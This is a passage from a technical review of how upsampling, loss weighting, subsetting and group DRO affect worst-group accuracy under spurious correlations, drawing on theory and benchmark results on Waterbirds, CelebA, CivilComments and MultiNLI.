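- There are at least 100 minority examples, and therefore at least 200,000 majority examples.
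- The variance of the core feature's noise is at least 1.
- The variance of the spurious feature's noise is at most $1/(16\log(100\,n_{\text{maj}}))$, or about 0.004 with 200,000 majority examples.
- The noise features are small enough that memorising is not too cheap, with $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}\le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$.

With enough noise features, the worst-group error is then very likely to be at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing. This is true of both ordinary and weighted training, since both end at the max-margin classifier. Without noise features, weighted training has a worst-group error below one quarter, given unlimited data, a core variance of 1 and a spurious feature without noise. Relying on the core feature alone would give a worst-group error of 16%.

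A minority of one in 2,001 is far smaller than any in the standard benchmarks, so the theorem shows that the failure is possible but not that it is common. Sagawa and colleagues ran a simulation under milder conditions, with 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority groups. Each example had 100 noisy core features and 100 much less noisy spurious ones. They trained linear classifiers with the weighted loss on random transformations of these inputs and changed the model size by varying the number of transformations.

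The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the training data. For very large models, the error levelled off at about 55%, even though their average error was lower than the small models'. Without weights, worst-group error was above 48% at every size. Weighting therefore helped the small models considerably but did not help the large ones.

Sagawa and colleagues then changed one property of the data at a time. When they replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. When they made the training groups equal in size, large models had lower worst-group errors than all the small ones. Making models larger was therefore harmful only when the data had both a spurious attribute and unequal groups. These results fit the memorisation argument well. The researchers also found that larger image classifiers had higher worst-group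 errors.

The argument assumes that networks rely on the spurious feature because it is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other reasons, and suggest that networks could also neglect a core feature that is accurate but complex. The artificial example from Idrissi and colleagues supports the broader point that noise is not the only possible reason. The values of its core feature are only a quarter as large as those of the spurious feature, so a classifier needs four times the weight on the core feature to get the same margin, which adds 16 times as much to $\|w\|^2$. The upsampled classifier's worst-group accuracy fell when training went on too long, even though the core feature alone could separate the classes.

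### Why stopping early helps

Early in training, no group has negligible loss, so the weights have their full effect. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examined this phase in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, using images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, a small convolutional network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. When they weighted the loss by the inverse of each class's frequency, the network made balanced progress on all the classes by step 70.

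They explained this order with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It gives every training example its own freely adjustable list of numbers, which a linear layer turns into class scores. The model can fit any labels, so it stands for a very large network. Training fits the scores to a table of the correct labels, using squared loss. A standard decomposition splits this table into separate distinctions between classes, each with a *singular value* $\sigma_i$ that measures how much of the table it accounts for. The model learns each distinction along an S-shaped curve. If training starts from very small values, the time this takes is

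$$T_i\propto\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\ \text{ with the ordinary loss, and }\ T_i\propto\frac{1}{\sigma_i\lambda_i}\ \text{ with the weighted loss,}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the average weight of the examples involved in the distinction. Common classes have larger singular values, so the model learns to tell them apart sooner. Weighting gives the rare classes a larger $\lambda_i$, which makes up for their small $\sigma_i$. The table applies the formulas to four classes when the common ones are ten times as large as the rare ones. Only the ratios within a column matter.

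| Distinction | Singular value | Time, ordinary loss | Time, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common class from the other | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Common classes from rare ones | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| One rare class from the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

With the ordinary loss, the slowest distinction takes 3.16 times as long to learn as the fastest. In general, when the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, it takes $\sqrt R$ times as long, a ratio that grows without limit as $R$ increases. With the weighted loss, the slowest distinction in the example takes only 13% longer than the fastest, and the difference can never exceed $\sqrt2-1$, or 41%. Both losses lead to the same final scores, so the only benefit of weighting is in what the model has learned by a given point in training.

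This calculation weights each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size. Full balancing, which weights each class in inverse proportion to its size, would make the model learn to distinguish the rare classes $\sqrt R$ times as fast as the common ones. But the network in the digit experiment used full balancing and learned all classes at similar rates. The model therefore predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

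Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied classes rather than groups, and their model has no input features, so it cannot represent competition between bird and background features. Two other papers address that competition directly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tracks a network's predictions for landbirds on land during ordinary training and finds that the part due to spurious features settles much faster than the part due to core features. It also proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature gets ahead early if its strength, adjusted for how often it disagrees with the label, exceeds that of the core feature.

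*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on data with a simple spurious feature and a more complex core feature. Its theory predicts that balancing the data by discarding majority examples makes the network learn the spurious feature more slowly early in training. In the paper's experiments, however, the network retained the spurious feature even after learning the core one. Slower early learning of the spurious feature gives the core feature more time to develop, but does not guarantee that the core feature will replace it.

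Idrissi and colleagues suggest a further reason why stopping early helps, which is that a briefly trained upsampled network has seen only part of the majority. After $k$ random draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples drawn is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^k\right).$$

They state that their best upsampling run on CelebA was similar to subsetting because it stopped after three epochs and had seen 44% of the majority examples. But by their own formula, a run sees 44% after one epoch, about 83% after three, and 97% after six, which is the number of epochs their table of selected settings lists for CelebA. The explanation is more plausible for Waterbirds, where the best run did stop after three epochs and would have seen about 64% of the landbirds on land.

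### Weight decay and other remedies

The effect of balancing fades because the network's weights grow without limit, so penalising their size can preserve it. The usual penalty, L2 regularisation or *weight decay*, adds a multiple of $\|w\|^2$ to the loss. Training then converges to a finite $w$, where every example still has some loss and the balance between groups still affects the solution. In the four-point example, the tilt would stay at a fixed angle instead of shrinking to zero.

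Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored part of the effect of their class weights. Dropout did not restore it, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training without directly limiting the size of the network's weights. This contrast supports the max-margin explanation. The results also point to a practical problem, because the effect of a given set of class weights depends on the strength of a penalty that seems unrelated to them.

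Sagawa and colleagues found the same dependence in their simulated data. With 10,000 random transformations and the weighted loss, worst-group error was lowest when the penalty was too strong for the model to fit all the training examples, while average error was lowest with almost no penalty. Without the weights, worst-group error was high at every penalty strength, so the penalty was useful only in combination with them. Consistent with this, Idrissi and colleagues selected a weight decay of 1 for upsampling on Waterbirds but only 0.01 for subsetting.

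Byrd and Lipton's class weights still had some effect on a ResNet after 1,000 epochs, but not once they removed batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. They could not explain why. ResNets are the image networks common in research on Waterbirds and CelebA, and they normally include batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton's clearest results therefore come from networks that lack an important component of those used in most spurious-correlation experiments.

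Another remedy is to change the loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) describes earlier work in which a "vector scaling" loss worked in large models, where weights had been ineffective. Ordinary weighting multiplies the loss, but vector scaling can multiply the classifier's score by a factor for each class or group. This changes the constraint so that some examples need a larger margin than others, however long training lasts. If the copied points in the four-point example needed twice the margin of the others, the final direction would be 27° from the original one.

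### How close real training comes to the limit

Training converges to the max-margin classifier very slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved that the training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the distance from the max-margin direction usually shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$. They also trained a convolutional network on small photographs for 4,000 epochs. Over the last 2,000 epochs, with training error already at zero, the training loss fell from 0.0001 to 0.00003, but the size of the last layer's weights rose by only 6%.

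Whether training reaches the max-margin classifier also depends on the algorithm. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, had not reached it after two million epochs. But class weights also lost their influence in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with Adam, so the fading does not seem to require convergence to that classifier.

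Hill and colleagues measured the distance on the spurious-correlation benchmarks. They froze trained networks and refitted only the last layer on held-out data, without regularisation. This is linear classification, the case the theorem covers. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer had not converged to the max-margin classifier.

A network can lose most of the benefit of balancing long before it reaches the max-margin solution. The 62-fold weight on a picture of a waterbird on land gives it no extra pull once its margin exceeds a landbird's by 4.1. The network can reach that margin by memorising the picture, while the boundary as a whole is still far from its final position. The max-margin theorem therefore gives the direction in which training moves, but it can't be used to predict worst-group accuracy after a normal training run.

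Hill and colleagues also tested whether margins predict accuracy in practice by correlating the smallest margin in each held-out group with the test accuracy on that group, over three runs per dataset. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA. On CivilComments they were near zero, between −0.14 and 0.06.

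## Upsampling compared with loss weighting and discarding data

Upsampling, loss weighting and subsetting have the same ideal solution, but they can produce very different classifiers in practice. The differences grow as training continues, and subsetting often stays the most robust, even though it discards most of the data.

### Worst-group accuracy over a training run

Hill and colleagues compared the three methods under full group balancing. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI, with three random seeds each. By default, they trained for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on the other datasets, with a weak weight decay of 0.0001. They tracked worst-group accuracy on the test set throughout.

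| Dataset | Upsampling | Loss weighting | Subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No collapse | Mild decline | No collapse |
| CelebA | Collapse | Collapse | No collapse |
| CivilComments | Collapse | Collapse | No collapse |
| MultiNLI | No collapse | Collapse | No collapse |

"Collapse" here means that worst-group accuracy rose and then fell steeply during training. Hill and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact accuracies.

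LaBonte and colleagues had already found the same pattern with class balancing. They trained ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They did not stop early, and they trained on CelebA for about three times the usual number of steps. With both upsampling and loss weighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, and they report that it ended no better than with ordinary training. The collapse on CelebA also occurred with two other families of image networks.

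The two papers share four authors and a code library, so neither independently confirms the other. But Idrissi and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined with group upsampling, while it stayed more stable with group subsetting.

### Is repetition the cause?

LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits the minority group within the minority class, because upsampling repeats that group's examples often and loss weighting gives them large weights. On CelebA, class upsampling draws each blond portrait about 3.4 times per epoch and each non-blond one about 0.6 times. Group upsampling draws each portrait of a blond man 29 times per epoch.

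The number of repetitions does not predict where the collapse occurs, however. If an epoch has as many draws as the dataset has examples, Hill and colleagues' group-upsampled runs drew each example in the smallest group about this often:

| Dataset | Draws of each example over the whole run | Did upsampling collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,140 | No |
| CelebA | 590 | Yes |
| MultiNLI | 450 | No |
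| CivilComments | 106 | Yes |

The collapse occurred on the dataset with the least repetition but not on the one with the most. Overfitting may still be the cause, but it must also depend on something besides repetition, such as how hard the minority examples are to learn without memorising them. LaBonte and colleagues point out that CelebA and CivilComments have the largest class imbalances, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.8 to 1. Neither paper varied the imbalance alone to test whether it causes the collapse.

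### Subsetting by class and by group

Class subsetting does not have the same effect on every dataset. LaBonte and colleagues found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but raised it on CelebA, and they explain the difference by the make-up of the larger class. The expected group sizes show what they mean:

| Group | All data | Class subset | Group subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 56 |
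| Landbird on water | 184 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 56 |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 12,550 | 1,387 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 11,717 | 1,387 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 | 1,387 |

On Waterbirds, class subsetting removes more than two thirds of the landbirds on water, which were already scarce. On CelebA, it removes only non-blond people, who are numerous among both men and women. All the blond men remain, and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

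On Waterbirds, group subsetting keeps as many minority pictures as class subsetting, including only 56 landbirds on water, and about 2,000 fewer majority pictures. Yet Idrissi and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with the group subset and 82.4% with the class subset. The main advantage of group subsetting must therefore be that it removes the correlation between bird and background, which class subsetting leaves at 95%. Hill and colleagues instead write that group subsetting works well because it avoids removing so many minority examples, but this is inconsistent with the counts in the table.

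### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise between subsetting and upsampling, which they call *mixture balancing*. They tested it only on classes, and it has three steps:

1. Choose a class ratio between 1:1 and the ratio in the original data.
2. Discard random examples of the larger class until the data have that ratio.
3. Train on what remains, upsampling the smaller class so that mini-batches contain both classes equally often on average.

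A ratio of 1:1 is the same as subsetting, and the original ratio is the same as upsampling. With a ratio of $r$:1, training draws each example of the smaller class $(r+1)/2$ times per pass. On CivilComments, a ratio of 3:1 keeps about 91,500 of the 238,523 non-toxic comments and draws each toxic comment twice per pass, compared with 4.4 times for ordinary class upsampling. The network therefore trains on a more varied majority class than with subsetting, and repeats minority examples less often than with upsampling.

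Mixture balancing worked best at a 2:1 ratio on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy of 81.1% was only slightly above the 79.9% from class upsampling. On CivilComments, the best ratio was 3:1, with 77.6%. On CelebA, plain subsetting was best, at 74.1%, but mixture balancing still greatly reduced the collapse. Figures are averages over three seeds.

LaBonte and colleagues also tested whether the discarding step matters. They kept the full dataset and changed only the sampling probabilities, so that mini-batches had the chosen class ratio. This did worse than mixture balancing, which they attribute to the remaining class imbalance. The comparison does not isolate the effect of discarding, because only mixture balancing uses balanced mini-batches.

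Choosing the ratio does not necessarily require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues chose the same method on all three datasets whether they selected it by its lowest accuracy on any class or by worst-group accuracy.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also reports that intermediate settings work better. Its debiasing method includes a sampling rule with an exponent that controls how strongly it favours minority groups, with 1 as the standard value. The best exponent was about 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on both CelebA and MetaShift, another image dataset. Much higher values made training unstable.

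### How much each method depends on regularisation

Early stopping can prevent much of the collapse, and strong weight decay can help too. To measure how much the methods rely on them, Idrissi and colleagues first chose the best of 50 random settings for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. They then repeated the selection using only runs with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks.

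| Method | All settings allowed | Weak regularisation only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% | 9.4 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2% | 69.7% | 6.5 |
| Class subsetting | 69.6% | 61.1% | 8.5 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4% | 66.4% | 12.0 |
| Group subsetting | 78.8% | 77.3% | 1.5 |

With all settings allowed, group upsampling and group subsetting perform almost equally well. With weak regularisation, group upsampling is only 2.3 points better than ordinary training, while group subsetting is 13.2 points better. Group subsetting, the stable method, leaves no correlation in the data for the network to fit. Class subsetting also discards data but lost 8.5 points, so discarding data is not enough to make a method stable.

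Ordinary training also lost 9.4 points, so most of the decline is not specific to upsampling. Long training lowers worst-group accuracy when the data contain a spurious correlation, and upsampling does not prevent this.

Upsampling with early stopping resembles subsetting less than Idrissi and colleagues suggest. After one epoch on CelebA, the upsampled network has trained on about 30,000 different non-blond men and as many non-blond women, while the group subset contains only 1,387 of each. By its best epoch, the upsampled run had also drawn each blond man about 180 times, compared with eight times in the subsetting run.

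### Why discarding data can help

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain why more data can fail to improve a max-margin classifier, contrary to standard learning theory. Very long training approaches this classifier in the linear case. Its position depends only on the outermost training examples, and a larger group tends to have more extreme outliers.

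The simplest case has two classes and one feature. The majority class is centred at $-\mu$ and the minority class at $+\mu$, with the same spread. Let $M_p$ be the distance from the centre of the majority class to its outermost example on the side facing the other class, and $M_m$ the same distance for the minority class. The max-margin boundary lies halfway between these two examples, at

$$\theta=\tfrac12\big[(-\mu+M_p)+(\mu-M_m)\big]=\tfrac12\,(M_p-M_m).$$

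The error of the worse-off class is lowest when the boundary is at zero. Suppose both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 10,000 majority examples and 100 minority examples. On average, $M_p$ is then 3.85 and $M_m$ is 2.51, so the boundary lies 0.67 too close to the minority class. With $\mu=3.5$, this raises the error on the minority class from 0.02% to 0.23%. If the majority class is cut to 100 examples, the two outliers are on average equally far from their class means, and the boundary is centred on zero.

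Loss weighting and upsampling cannot correct this shift in the limit of long training, because they leave the outliers where they are.

The argument depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how far rare examples can lie from the centre. If the feature is instead spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the outermost of 100 examples is 0.490 from the centre and the outermost of 10,000 is 0.4999, so the boundary moves by only 0.005. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that discarding data gives no reliable advantage in such cases.

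They also prove a version for groups, with one core feature and one spurious feature. The centres of the majority and minority groups within a class are $2\|\psi\|$ apart, where $\psi$ is the shift caused by the attribute. If the majority groups extend further from their centres than the minority groups do, by at least this distance plus a small allowance for chance, they surround the minority groups. Ordinary training then converges to the classifier it would have learned without the minority examples, and group subsetting has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training with high probability.

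This condition is restrictive. With 10,000 examples in each majority group and 100 in each minority group, the difference in reach is only about 1.3 standard deviations for normally distributed features. The theorem therefore covers only attributes that shift the features slightly. A background that a network can recognise easily may shift them much more. Sagawa and colleagues' argument about memorising examples fits that case better, since it assumes a spurious feature with very little noise.

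Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their explanation on Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way with one whose last layer they refitted on a group-balanced subset. They repeated the comparison using only the four combinations of features that explained about 99% of the variation, because their theory works best with few dimensions.

| Dataset | Features | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, subset |
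|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | Top 4 | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | All 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | Top 4 | 40% | 83% |

The gains are large, but any explanation of why balancing works would predict them. More specific evidence for the theory is that the groups' features had longer tails than evenly spread features would, but so do most natural measurements. The experiment did not include an upsampled or loss-weighted last layer for comparison, so it could not show whether discarding outliers helped. Hill and colleagues found that refitted last layers remain far from the max-margin classifier, which also counts against applying the theory directly.

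### How much the majority examples are worth

Discarding data would do little harm if the discarded examples contained almost nothing useful about the minority. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) prove in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* that this can happen. They measure *excess risk*, which is how far a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error, on test data with equal shares of majority and minority examples. They then ask how small any algorithm can keep this excess on the hardest problem in a broad class.

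In their first setting, the minority is a class, there is one feature between 0 and 1, and the only assumption is that the density of each class changes gradually along it. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples, the smallest achievable worst-case excess risk satisfies

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}\ \le\ \text{excess risk}\ \le\ \frac{C}{n_{\min}^{1/3}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. A simple subsetting method achieves the upper bound. It discards majority examples until the classes are equal, divides the feature into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ intervals, and predicts the more common label in each. The number of majority examples appears in neither bound. Even with perfect knowledge of the majority class, an algorithm still has to estimate where the minority class is denser, and only minority examples provide that information. Halving the bounds takes eight times as many of them.

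In the second setting, the groups occupy different parts of the feature range, but the relation between feature and label is the same in both. Here majority examples can help where the groups overlap. The lower bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}},$$

where the overlap $\tau$ is 0 if the groups share no part of the range and 1 if their distributions are identical. If the majority is 19 times as large as the minority, as in each class of Waterbirds, the majority examples contribute little when the overlap is well below 5%. At an overlap of 50%, the bound is 43% lower than at zero.

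The practical case for upsampling over subsetting is that it keeps examples from which a network could learn structure shared between groups. In Waterbirds, the same kinds of bird appear on both land and water backgrounds. A network that can separate the bird from the background can learn what a tern looks like from pictures of terns on water and use this for terns on land. The worst-case analysis does not assume such structure. Pictures with land and water backgrounds overlap very little as whole images, so the bound seems to imply that subsetting loses nothing on Waterbirds. Chatterji and colleagues say that an algorithm has to exploit additional structure to beat subsetting.

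In a small experiment, Chatterji and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using a weighted loss and early stopping. They started with 2,500 cat images and 500 dog images and used 80% of each for training. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original ratio was less than 2 points better than adding only the dogs. The experiment had imbalanced classes but no spurious attribute, so it supports the first theorem more directly than the second.

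### When weighting beats discarding

*Thumb on the Scale* analyses last-layer retraining, where loss weighting is clearly better. This method fits a linear classifier to the features of a frozen network. There are often more examples than features, so the classifier cannot fit all the examples and the loss weights still affect the solution.

The analysis assumes two normally distributed classes and squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of the smaller and larger class, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The usual weight for the smaller class is $\pi_-/\pi_+$. The weight that equalises the two error rates is larger:

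$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

When the smaller class has 20% of the data and the two classes together have five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 and the better weight is 7. If each class centre is two standard deviations from the midpoint, the paper's formulas give an error rate of 5.5% in both classes with the better weight and 9.1% with subsetting. The lowest possible rate is 2.3%. Subsetting does worse because it leaves only two examples per feature. The difference disappears as the number of examples grows.

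No finite weight equalises the errors if $\delta$ is at least $2\pi_+$, which is when a balanced subset would contain no more examples than features.

This limit may help explain a contrary result from Hill and colleagues, who found that subsetting was consistently better than the other two methods for refitting the last layer on CelebA. Their held-out set had about 9,900 portraits for 2,048 features, so $\delta$ was about 0.2. At that value, the theory would require the smaller class to make up more than 10% of the data, but blond men made up only 0.9%. This is only an analogy, because the theory covers two classes rather than four groups.

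### Why upsampling can be steadier than loss weighting

Upsampling and loss weighting keep the same data, so neither tails nor lost examples can explain why they behave differently. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) attribute the difference to gradient noise. Both methods push the network in the same direction on average, but upsampling takes frequent small steps while loss weighting takes rare large ones.

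Their first example has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and two groups. The best value is $\theta=1$, where only the second group affects training. That group makes up 10% of the data but should have 60% of the influence, so loss weighting multiplies its loss by 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, which sets the size of the training steps, the two methods behave as follows near $\theta=1$:

| Method | How often the second group comes up | Effect on the distance to $\theta=1$ | Average change in squared distance |
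|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 60% of steps | Halves it | × 0.55 |
| Loss weighting | 10% of steps | Doubles it, on the other side | × 1.30 |

Upsampling therefore settles at the best value, while loss weighting overshoots and moves away from it. In An and colleagues' simulation, the weighted run moved to a worse solution at $\theta=-1$ after a few steps. Upsampling is stable in this example for learning rates up to 2, but loss weighting is stable only up to one third. A second example shows that loss weighting can also favour the worse solution at small learning rates, because its noise is greatest near the better one.

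The size of the effect on the benchmarks can be estimated from the group sizes. If examples in all groups have gradients of equal size, the mean squared gradient of a single draw under loss weighting, relative to upsampling, is

$$\sum_{g}\frac{(1/G)^2}{\hat p_g},$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $\hat p_g$ is the share of group $g$. This is 7.3 for Waterbirds, 8.1 for CelebA, 7.4 for MultiNLI and 2.6 for CivilComments. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, Waterbirds and MultiNLI were the two datasets on which loss weighting declined and upsampling did not. Both have high values, which fits the noise explanation. Hill and colleagues instead suggest that loss weighting on MultiNLI gave too much weight to noisy minority examples, but upsampling gives these examples the same weight on average. Noise cannot explain the collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, where both methods failed.

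An and colleagues' experiments did not involve spurious attributes. In one, a three-layer network predicted whether a bank's customers would subscribe to a deposit, with about eight refusals for each subscription. After five epochs of training, it scored 0.952 with upsampling, 0.931 with loss weighting and 0.928 with neither, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of customers and 0.5 is chance. In another experiment, on predicting house prices, upsampling gave 12% to 15% lower error than loss weighting. The bank experiment used the optimiser's default learning rate for all methods. According to the theory, loss weighting needs a smaller one, so tuning the rate might have narrowed the difference.

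### Costs in data, time and tuning

All three methods need a group label for every training example to balance groups. They differ most in how much data they use and how long they take. The table uses the best settings that Idrissi and colleagues found for each dataset and gives the number of examples processed in training up to the best epoch.

| Dataset | Share of data kept by group subsetting | Examples processed, upsampling | Examples processed, subsetting |
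|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 14,000 | 39,000 |
| CelebA | 3.4% | 1,009,000 | 45,000 |
| CivilComments | 18.9% | 807,000 | 163,000 |
| MultiNLI | 4.4% | 412,000 | 51,000 |

Group upsampling took 5 to 22 times as much computation as group subsetting on the three large datasets. On Waterbirds, subsetting took almost three times as much as upsampling, because its best run trained for 175 epochs on its 224 pictures, while the upsampled run stopped after three epochs. The median time per epoch over all the benchmarks was 5 minutes for group subsetting, 33 for group upsampling and 39 for ordinary training. Loss weighting processes as many examples per epoch as upsampling does.

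Subsetting usually lowers average accuracy. Hill and colleagues found that its average accuracy was consistently lower during training than that of the other methods, which they attribute to the lack of data.

Upsampling is harder to tune. Its results depend heavily on when training stops, and choosing that point by worst-group accuracy requires validation data with group labels. The best group-upsampling run on every benchmark used a learning rate of 0.00001, the smallest that Idrissi and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might have worked better. Group subsetting always did best at 0.0001, in the middle of the range. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsetting first, because it trains faster and depends less on regularisation.

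Loss weighting is easy to add to existing code because it leaves the sampling unchanged, but it is the most sensitive to the learning rate. In An and colleagues' first example, the largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the weight on the rare group. Group balancing gives waterbirds on land a weight of 21.4, so by the same rule, loss weighting would need a learning rate about 21 times smaller than upsampling. Larger mini-batches reduce the problem by averaging out some of the noise.

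## Results across datasets

Group upsampling improves worst-group accuracy over ordinary training on almost every benchmark, but the gain ranges from one or two points to more than twenty. The gain depends on the dataset and on how well the researchers tuned ordinary training.

### The reference comparison

Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same tuning effort, which makes their results the usual reference. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and a pretrained BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and kept the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Training lasted up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets.

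The comparison includes *group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Balancing fixes the weight of each group in advance, while group DRO keeps shifting weight during training to the group with the highest current loss. Its aim is to solve

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,L_g(f),$$

where the group weights $q_g$ add up to one. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

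| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group upsampling | Group subsetting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.0 ± 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

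Group upsampling gained 10.7 points on CivilComments, 4.6 on CelebA, 2.1 on Waterbirds and 2.0 on MultiNLI. The error bars of ordinary training and group upsampling overlap on all of these datasets except CivilComments, but overlapping bars don't rule out a real difference. With five runs per method, a t-test puts the three smaller gaps close to the usual 5% threshold ($t$ between 2.5 and 2.9) and the CivilComments gap far beyond it ($t=8.7$). The test doesn't account for variation from the choice of test examples, which matters on CelebA because its worst group has so few portraits.

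Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods that use group labels with one another and found only one significant difference, group DRO's lead on MultiNLI. They did not test group upsampling against ordinary training.

Group upsampling also depended less on finding the best settings. On CelebA, its five best combinations of settings scored between 82.8% and 84.4%, while the five best for ordinary training scored between 75.4% and 80.8%. The fifth-best combination for group upsampling beat the best one for ordinary training on every dataset except Waterbirds, where it was 0.2 points behind.

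### The MultiNLI exception

On MultiNLI, group DRO was 8.4 points ahead of group upsampling, the next best method. Group DRO's whole lead in the averages comes from this dataset, since both methods average 81.3% over the other three.

Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the spurious correlation in MultiNLI is too mild for balancing to help. Negation words help with only a small part of the data, so a network has to learn other features. A rule that answers "contradiction" when the second sentence contains a negation word and "entailment" otherwise is right for 38.1% of the training pairs, compared with 33.4% for always answering "entailment". On Waterbirds, predicting the bird type from the background is right for 95.0% of the training images, compared with 76.8% for always answering "landbird".

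Balancing completely removes even a mild correlation, but it can leave some of the training data unused. Although only 7.1% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain a negation word, group upsampling draws them half the time. On average, it draws each entailment with negation about 23 times per epoch and each entailment without negation once every two epochs. The best run stopped after two epochs, so it never used about a third of the majority pairs. Group DRO can instead give the rare groups only as much weight as their losses require.

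The direct evidence for this explanation is a single sentence pair, which Idrissi and colleagues describe as cherry-picked. In the first sentence, the narrator examines some coffee cups while remembering who had brought the coffee. In the second, the narrator has forgotten who prepared it. The group DRO model correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, and its answer depended strongly on the word "remembering". The two group-balanced models got the pair wrong.

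*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a larger benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets, offers better support. On MultiNLI, group DRO again had higher worst-group accuracy than upsampling, 76.0% against 72.3%. Upsampling lowered average accuracy from 80.9% to 77.2%, while group DRO left it at 81.1%. Upsampling therefore did reduce the network's general skill at the task, as the explanation implies. But the gap in worst-group accuracy was less than half as large as in the earlier study, so some of the earlier gap probably came from the choice of training settings.

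The correlation in CivilComments is also weak, yet upsampling did better than group DRO there, so a mild correlation can't be the whole explanation. The two datasets also differ in how common the attribute is. About 40% of the comments in CivilComments mention an identity, so raising that share to half changes the data far less than it does on MultiNLI. Neither paper tested whether this difference affects the results.

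### Choosing the model

All the results in the reference table depend on a validation set with group labels. Idrissi and colleagues also selected models by their average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
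| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsetting | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group upsampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsetting | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

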